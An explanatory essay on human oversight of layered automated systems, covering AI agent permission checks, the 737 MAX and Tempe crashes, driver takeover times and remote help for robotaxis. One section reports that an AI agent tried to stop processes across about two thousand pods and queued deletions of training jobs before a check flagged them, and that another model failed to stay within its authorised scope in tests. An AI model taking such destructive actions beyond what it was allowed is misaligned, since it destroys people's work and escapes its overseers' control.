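The same command can also be acceptable in one situation and not in another. Anthropic notes that sending code to a repository may be routine if the repository belongs to the team, and a leak if it is public. Its automatic check therefore looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, it looks up what those changes are. Both lookups replace part of a vague question with a fact that a program can check.

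Anthropic also set some limits, called hard denies, that an ordinary request can't lift. For example, the check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets somewhere external. A user who wants to do that has to switch the check off or run the command personally. Organisations can add rules of their own. Like the edge of the loading dock, these rules hold whatever the task is. But a language model has to recognise that a command falls under a rule, and it can be wrong. The dock filter has a proof, given its assumptions, whereas the automatic check had a detection rate of 89 per cent in Anthropic's trial.

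A stricter method is to limit what the agent can do. If the agent's own account can't assign administrative roles, the agent can't assign one even if it misreads the request. Someone has to set these permissions in advance, though, and an agent with very narrow ones will fail at legitimate jobs. The person may then tire of the failures and grant broad access, which brings back the original problem.

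### Testing a limit that has no formula

As with the billing request, an agent at Anthropic went too far during a long session. Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. According to Anthropic, the automatic check flagged these commands before they ran.

Both companies responded partly by stopping some work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity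 evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

A pause gives developers time to add safeguards, but it does not itself limit the lower layers. The shelved release is more informative because OpenAI tested whether the model stayed within its scope and acted on the result. Nobody can yet state this property as a formula, so such tests may be the best evidence available, though they cover only the situations the testers set up.

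### What a report leaves out

Designers deliberately leave detail out of the reports that lower layers send up. In the layered control of an aircraft that Matni and colleagues describe, the upper layer sends down a path and the lower layer sends back the tracking error, which is how far the aircraft is from that path. The upper layer doesn't need the position of every control surface. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) describes the trade-off for groups of software agents, where leaders miss what is happening below them if the lower agents report too little and can't keep up if they report everything.

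A report is sufficient for a decision if any two situations that produce the same report also call for the same decision. Poole and Mackworth's delivery robot fails this test because its middle layer reports "not arrived" both when a wall has trapped the robot and when the robot needed another 20 steps. The person should choose another route in the first case and raise the step limit in the second, but can't tell from the report which case it is. Adding a yes-or-no answer on whether the robot was still getting closer would often be enough.

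Whether a report is sufficient depends on the decision it informs, so a report that suits a planner may not suit a person. "Billing access granted" would be true and sufficient for a program that only needs to know whether to start the next step, but it would leave out the one fact that matters to the person responsible for the account.

A progress report can mislead in a similar way. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares robot planners on a set of tabletop tasks. Planners that didn't check whether a whole sequence of movements was physically possible tended to complete many subgoals but very rarely finished the task. A person who saw "four of five steps complete" would think the robot had nearly succeeded, even though one of the four may have put an object where it made the fifth step impossible.

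Sometimes the lower layer has the information and simply doesn't pass it up. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) describes a robot with two arms whose motion planner recorded the reasons for its failures. People could see them on a display, but other programs couldn't read them. The researchers changed the planner so that each failure produces three reports:

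- a short comment from the motion planner, such as which two parts would collide
- the step of the plan at which the failure occurred
- a sentence that names the failed action, the arm and the collision or the unreachable object

The upper layer, a vision-language model, uses these reports to correct the plan. For example, when the arms would collide while slicing food, it can change what one arm does instead of guessing. A person could also use the same sentence, and could check the other two reports if it was unclear.

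### The Boeing 737 MAX

Missing information of this kind contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people in all. On both flights, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

MCAS worked in the background while pilots flew by hand. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It took this angle from a single sensor, which gave false high readings on both flights. Like the dock filter with a bad distance sensor, MCAS did what its designers had specified, but in response to a situation that didn't exist.

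Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash. One was that the flight manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for them to respond. The pilots knew that the nose kept dropping, but several faults can cause that, and they couldn't recognise it as the effect of a function they didn't know existed.

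Boeing had intended all 737 MAXs to have an alert for when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed, but it worked only on those with an optional gauge, which the Lion Air aircraft didn't have. The false reading did set off other warnings, including a shaking control column and messages about unreliable speed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) criticised Boeing for not considering how such a combination of alerts would affect pilots' responses. The crew had both of Moore's problems at once, because they got many warnings about the fault's effects but none that identified its cause.

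The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. They accurately recorded the speed and altitude problems in the maintenance log, but left out the shaking control column and what they had done about the stabiliser. According to the KNKT, as a result, neither the mechanics nor the next crew had this information. The log entry led the mechanics to work on the wrong problem.

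The investigations also show that a limit on each action does not necessarily limit the total. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots used their trim switches, so two activations that nobody counteracted would add up to 5 degrees. A software agent with a spending limit of 50 euros per purchase and no limit on the number of purchases has the same weakness.

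Telling pilots about the function was necessary but not enough. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued guidance after the first crash. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as the guidance advised, but then couldn't move the stabiliser by hand.

The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS and given pilots more information about it. MCAS now compares the two sensors' readings and stays off if they differ too much. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. The sensor alert works on every aircraft, and pilots train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

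## Takeovers and requests for help

The 737 MAX crews had to take over from a function they didn't know about while it was pushing the nose down. In a takeover, a person assumes the work of a lower, faster layer, as a driver does by grabbing the wheel. Remote assistance is less demanding. A distant person responds to the machine's request for help or suggests a course while the machine keeps driving or acting. For example, a helper who tells a robotaxi that it may pass a parked lorry stays at a slow layer and leaves the steering to the car.

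Both have to meet the same time condition:

time available > time to wait for a free person + notice + understand + decide + act

The time a person has to respond runs from the request until it is too late to prevent harm. If the machine makes no request, it runs from the moment the person could first have seen the problem. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, a car travels 210 metres during a 7-second response. If the car detects a stopped lorry from 200 metres away, it reaches the lorry before the driver has finished responding.

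A request to the driver in the seat doesn't have to wait behind requests from other cars, but the driver may take a long time to notice it and understand the situation. A remote helper may be fully alert but busy with another car. Neither is likely to respond as quickly as the pilots in the tracking experiments, who were already watching the error.

Designers can also lengthen the time available. A car that can pull over and wait gives people minutes instead of seconds.

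### The person in reserve

Poole and Mackworth warn that drivers can steer or brake to avoid an accident only if they are paying attention, and that as cars become more automated, distracted drivers may be unable to redirect their attention in time. Forty years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation", which is mostly about industrial plants.

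Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators' skills also fade without practice, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, since something has probably gone wrong.

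The automation can also hide the problem. A controller that corrects for a growing fault keeps the system looking normal until it can correct no further. Suppose a car's tyre is slowly losing air and the car pulls to the right. The lane-keeping system steers a little further left each minute, so the driver does not feel the pull until taking the wheel, when it is already strong.

Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who has been watching a film and must take over from an automated car has only a few seconds to work out what is happening on the road.

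Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this loss of awareness in a 1995 experiment. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices. Its role ranged from none to making every decision. When it failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. They had seen the relevant information but understood less of what it meant. Intermediate levels of automation caused a smaller loss. Endsley and Kiris attributed most of the effect to people passively following the problem instead of actively working on it.

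The people in this experiment were making decisions rather than steering, so people who control only the higher levels can also lose track of what is happening, even though they don't have to react impossibly fast. A person who picks a destination and leaves every later choice to the machine may be poorly prepared to choose a new route when the machine can't continue.

### How long drivers take

Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeovers in a 2019 meta-analysis. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. This last result suggests that experiments with repeated takeovers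 make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road, where months may pass between requests.

Drivers also differed more from one another in the slower conditions, so a designer who allows for the average driver leaves out the most people in those conditions.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia covered 51 experiments. Drivers took over less well when they had been doing something else, particularly if it used the same senses or limbs as driving. There was only weak evidence that shorter notice harmed performance. The extra information that designers had so far provided during takeovers made no difference, so more displays may not solve the problem.

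Drivers who aren't in a hurry can take much longer. In a simulator study published in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no emergency ahead, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A non-urgent request may therefore go unanswered for many seconds, though these times don't measure how fast the drivers could have responded.

In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after automation handed back control. Drivers can also look straight at a hazard without acting. Victor and colleagues tested 76 people on a track in a car that steered and braked reliably for about half an hour, then failed to avoid an object ahead. Twenty-one hit the object while looking at it. A camera that checks where drivers are looking would have classified them as ready, but many seem to have expected the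 car to avoid the object.

### Ten seconds' notice

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which let drivers stop watching the road under certain conditions. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the system normally has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it stops waiting for a response.

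Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, but some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took longer. Under the regulation, if the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

When the car can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it has to issue the demand early enough to finish this manoeuvre before reaching it. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 to stop, so it has to issue the demand at least 524 metres ahead. No car can give that much warning of a lorry that overturns 100 metres in front of it. The regulation therefore requires the system to handle imminent collisions itself, with an emergency manoeuvre.

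The rule doesn't depend on drivers always meeting the time condition. Its weakness is that the car may stop somewhere dangerous, such as a motorway lane, and so avoid one hazard but create another.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

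| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It reclassifies her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second delay before acting |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and starts to slow the car |
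| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or just under 20 metres per second. It was roughly 110 metres from Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. An alert then, followed by an average takeover of 2.7 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in about 81 metres. But the system had not yet predicted that she would cross the car's path, partly because each time it reclassified her it discarded the record of her earlier movement. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had less than 24 metres left and needed about 28 to stop, even if braking began immediately.

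The alert at 0.2 seconds came too late for anyone to use. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, and they relied on the operator to handle real emergencies in the meantime. For that second, the system effectively left the fast layer's work to the operator without alerting her.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But Bainbridge had described this kind of monitoring as a job people can't do for long. The NTSB also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against the complacency that can develop after many uneventful hours. A few months before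 the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

Uber had also disabled the car's original automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, so the two wouldn't interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, which built the car, the original braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer, but they suggest that a working fast layer would have been a better safeguard than a person waiting to take over.

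### Phoning a friend

Robotaxis have no driver, so their requests for help go to a remote person. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to the "phone-a-friend" option on a quiz show. When the situation is ambiguous, the car contacts a person who can view its camera feeds and gets an answer.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these distant people may do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. Other companies' replies draw the line in different places:

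| Company | What the distant person may do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice, but never drive |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones that the vehicle proposes |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a specialist team can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used this outside training |
| Tesla | Change the car's path or nudge it a short distance; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |

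As a last resort, Tesla's operators can take over the car remotely, but only when it is stationary or nearly so. The low speed limit makes this far easier than remote driving on a motorway. With a link delay of a quarter of a second, a car at 10 mph moves about 1.1 metres before the operator sees where it was, compared with 7.5 metres at 30 metres per second.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car's request goes to a free helper with the right training, who answers it and returns to the pool rather than watching a particular car. The questions range from whether a car is clean to how it could get round an obstacle. The average response takes "a matter of seconds", including the signal delay, and the car can reject or delay a suggestion. In one example, a helper proposed a path, and the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride through it.

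This keeps the time-critical work in the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, treats this difference as a safety risk and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. But that research is about steering, and an extra tenth of a second matters little to advice that takes several seconds to give, as long as the car checks the advice against the current state of the road.

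How well a car can check a helper's advice is a bigger concern. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a helper gave it incorrect information. All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. If a helper suggests a path, the car can use its own sensors to check for cyclists. But if the car can't tell whether a bus is loading children and asks a helper, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers step in.

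Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, objects to how Waymo describes the arrangement. Waymo's help pages state that the car is responsible for its own driving "when in autonomous mode". Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, questions whether a car that has asked a person for help is really in autonomous mode. His objection has some force in cases like the school bus, where the helper never touched the steering but the car based its decision on information from the helper.

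### How many machines one person can supervise

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate this in 2003. Divide the time a machine can be left alone by the time that each intervention takes, then add one:

number of machines = time left alone/time per intervention + 1

If a car drives for an hour between requests and each request takes a helper 30 seconds, one helper can manage 60/0.5 + 1 = 121 cars, because the others can drive themselves while the helper deals with one. If the cars needed help every five minutes, the helper could manage only 11.

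Waymo has about 70 helpers on duty at any time and more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per helper. This ratio is rough because some cars are always parked or charging, and Waymo keeps its official ratio secret. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, a helper could serve 43 cars as long as each car drove at least 21 minutes between requests. Waymo says an interaction typically lasts only seconds, so 70 helpers may well be enough on an ordinary day.

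The formula is based on requests arriving one after another in rotation. In practice, two machines may need help at once, or the person may not notice that one needs help. In 2008, Cummings and Mitchell added such waits to a simulation of one operator with several drones, and the number of drones the operator could handle fell by up to 67 per cent. Most of the loss came from the operator not realising that a drone needed attention. Robotaxis largely avoid that problem by sending a request, but they may still have to wait while the operator helps another car.

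### Why averages mislead

If each car in a fleet of 600 asks for help once an hour, the fleet sends 10 requests a minute. Ten helpers who take 30 seconds per request can handle 20 a minute, so they are busy half the time. If the requests arrive at random and independently, the Erlang C formula from queueing theory gives only about a 4 per cent chance that a car asking for help has to wait.

Then something makes every car request help four times as often. The fleet now sends 40 requests a minute, but the helpers still clear 20, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After five minutes, close to 100 cars are waiting.

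If each car stands still until it gets its answer, the backlog grows more and more slowly, because waiting cars don't send new requests. It levels off when the cars still driving send 20 requests a minute. Each sends one every 15 minutes, so this happens with 300 cars driving and 300 waiting. Half the fleet is then standing in the street, and each car waits about 15 minutes for 30 seconds of help. If the surge lasts an hour, the helpers need roughly another 24 minutes afterwards to clear the queue.

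The supervision formula gives nearly the same answer with the surge figures. If each car asks for help every 15 minutes, one helper can supervise 31 cars, so ten helpers can supervise 310. It would be a mistake to use the yearly average and plan for 1,210 cars, because ten helpers couldn't supervise that many during a surge.

Hiring ten more people would only just keep up with the surge, and on an ordinary day they would all be idle three quarters of the time. The company could also share helpers between cities, since cities rarely have surges at the same time. Sharing fails if the helpers' network goes down, or if a software fault triggers help requests from every car at once.

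### The San Francisco power cut

A surge of this kind happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026), in its answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, and the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), allow us to put the day in order:

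| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation where the power cut began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the road |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation start to far exceed the usual number |
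| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets off, meets a disabled Waymo car on the way, and arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city gets more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The cars did well over the whole day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but that total doesn't show how many cars were stuck at six o'clock.

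Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. It notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. The rest, up to about 64, needed someone to come and collect the car. Stops of three minutes and forty minutes count equally as successes in the 96 per cent figure, and SFMTA complains that it has no access to the stops' durations or locations.

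People who needed a car moved also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers had less time to spare because the power cut had raised emergency calls by about 40 per cent. The city acknowledges that it can't tell from its records how much harm the stranded cars did and how much the power cut itself did.

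Waymo told Senator Markey that a car keeps making its own decisions after asking a helper for help, and usually resolves the question before an answer arrives. It told the California regulator that cars unsure about a dark traffic signal "wait until their requests are addressed". These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different requests. At those signals, the helper was approving single actions, and each car had a human in the loop in the narrow sense.

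Waiting makes sense for one car at a junction where a wrong move could cause a crash, but hundreds of cars following the same rule at once can block a district. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard to do by advising each car separately. Fortune (2025) quoted Koopman's judgement that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account of the queue supports him, except that the rule to stop and wait was itself part of the software.

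Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals. This reduces the number of requests without adding helpers, because a person working one level up gives one instruction about a district instead of hundreds of answers about junctions.

Waymo's remedy of marking blackouts covers only that cause of stoppages. It doesn't help a car that can't tell how deep the water is on a flooded road. In November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and cars again stopped in the road. Waymo paused its service in the city until conditions improved, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

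### Somewhere safe to wait

A safe waiting state is a condition that a machine can reach by itself and hold without harm until a person responds. For example, a car in a parking bay is in a safe waiting state, but one stopped in the middle of a junction isn't, even if its passenger is unhurt.

A machine with a safe state to fall back on has to ask for help while it can still reach that state. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second asks for help 150 metres before the last free parking bay. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 37.5 metres to stop, so the helper has 7.5 seconds to answer while the car covers the other 112.5 metres. If the answer comes in time, the car drives on. Otherwise it pulls into the bay, and the passenger loses a few minutes.

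In this design, a late answer causes delay rather than danger. Under Aurora's safety requirements, if nobody answers a request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and reduces the number of available cars when necessary, which helps keep a queue from forming. Poole and Mackworth mention published guidelines for AI designers that recommend a similar strategy, doing less when the system is uncertain.

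Slowing down early also gives the helper more time. If the car in the example were going half as fast, the helper would have almost 19 seconds, because the car would cover each metre more slowly and need only about 9 metres to stop.

A stopping place that is safe for one car may not be safe for fifty, because parking bays run out. It may also be safe for the car but not for other people. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a robotaxi that stopped at the scene of a shooting in Austin, in the way of people who needed to move quickly. A police officer had to get in and drive it away. The officer directly took over a fast layer of the system, despite being neither the car's driver nor its remote helper.

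At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, the city and Waymo agreed that companies relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. From July 2028, companies will need local technicians who can go to an incident, because remote advisers can't physically move a car. Companies will also have to notify local governments of systemwide failures and can face penalties for blocking emergency operations.

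A software agent can usually wait for an answer. But if it has switched off the old customer database and not yet started the new one, it does harm until the answer comes. It should ask before switching off the old database, just as the car should ask before the junction.

### Machines that cannot stop

An aeroplane can't stop in flight, but until it runs low on fuel it can circle while people think. With 45 minutes to spare, circling is a good waiting state for choosing another airport, but it doesn't help a pilot who is about to hit a mountain.

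In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) recommend human approval for discrete decisions with long periods between them, such as planning a trajectory. Where people may be too slow, they suggest letting the machine act by itself under human supervision. Both kinds of decision can arise on the same flight, so a single rule for the whole aircraft is not enough.

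The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System reverses the direction of the takeover by taking control from the pilot of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity). A fighter losing 150 metres of height every second would fall more than a kilometre during a 7-second human response, and the pilot may be unconscious.

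The designers worried about unwanted interventions as well as missed ones. They ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", and the system acts only after the point at which a pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch the system off. By the time Hobbs and Li wrote, it had been in service since late 2014 and had been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. That count doesn't include failures, but for a system with such a narrow job it is strong evidence. The job is manageable because the danger is easy to define and one simple manoeuvre nearly always helps.

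After the pull-up, the aircraft still needs somebody to fly it. It can wait indefinitely only on the ground, and to get there by itself it has to do the rest of the pilot's job. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020 for a small passenger aircraft, does this. If the pilot collapses, a passenger presses a button, and the system chooses an airport, flies there and lands. An aircraft without such a system needs a person who can land it, either on board or over a working remote link, before its fuel runs out.
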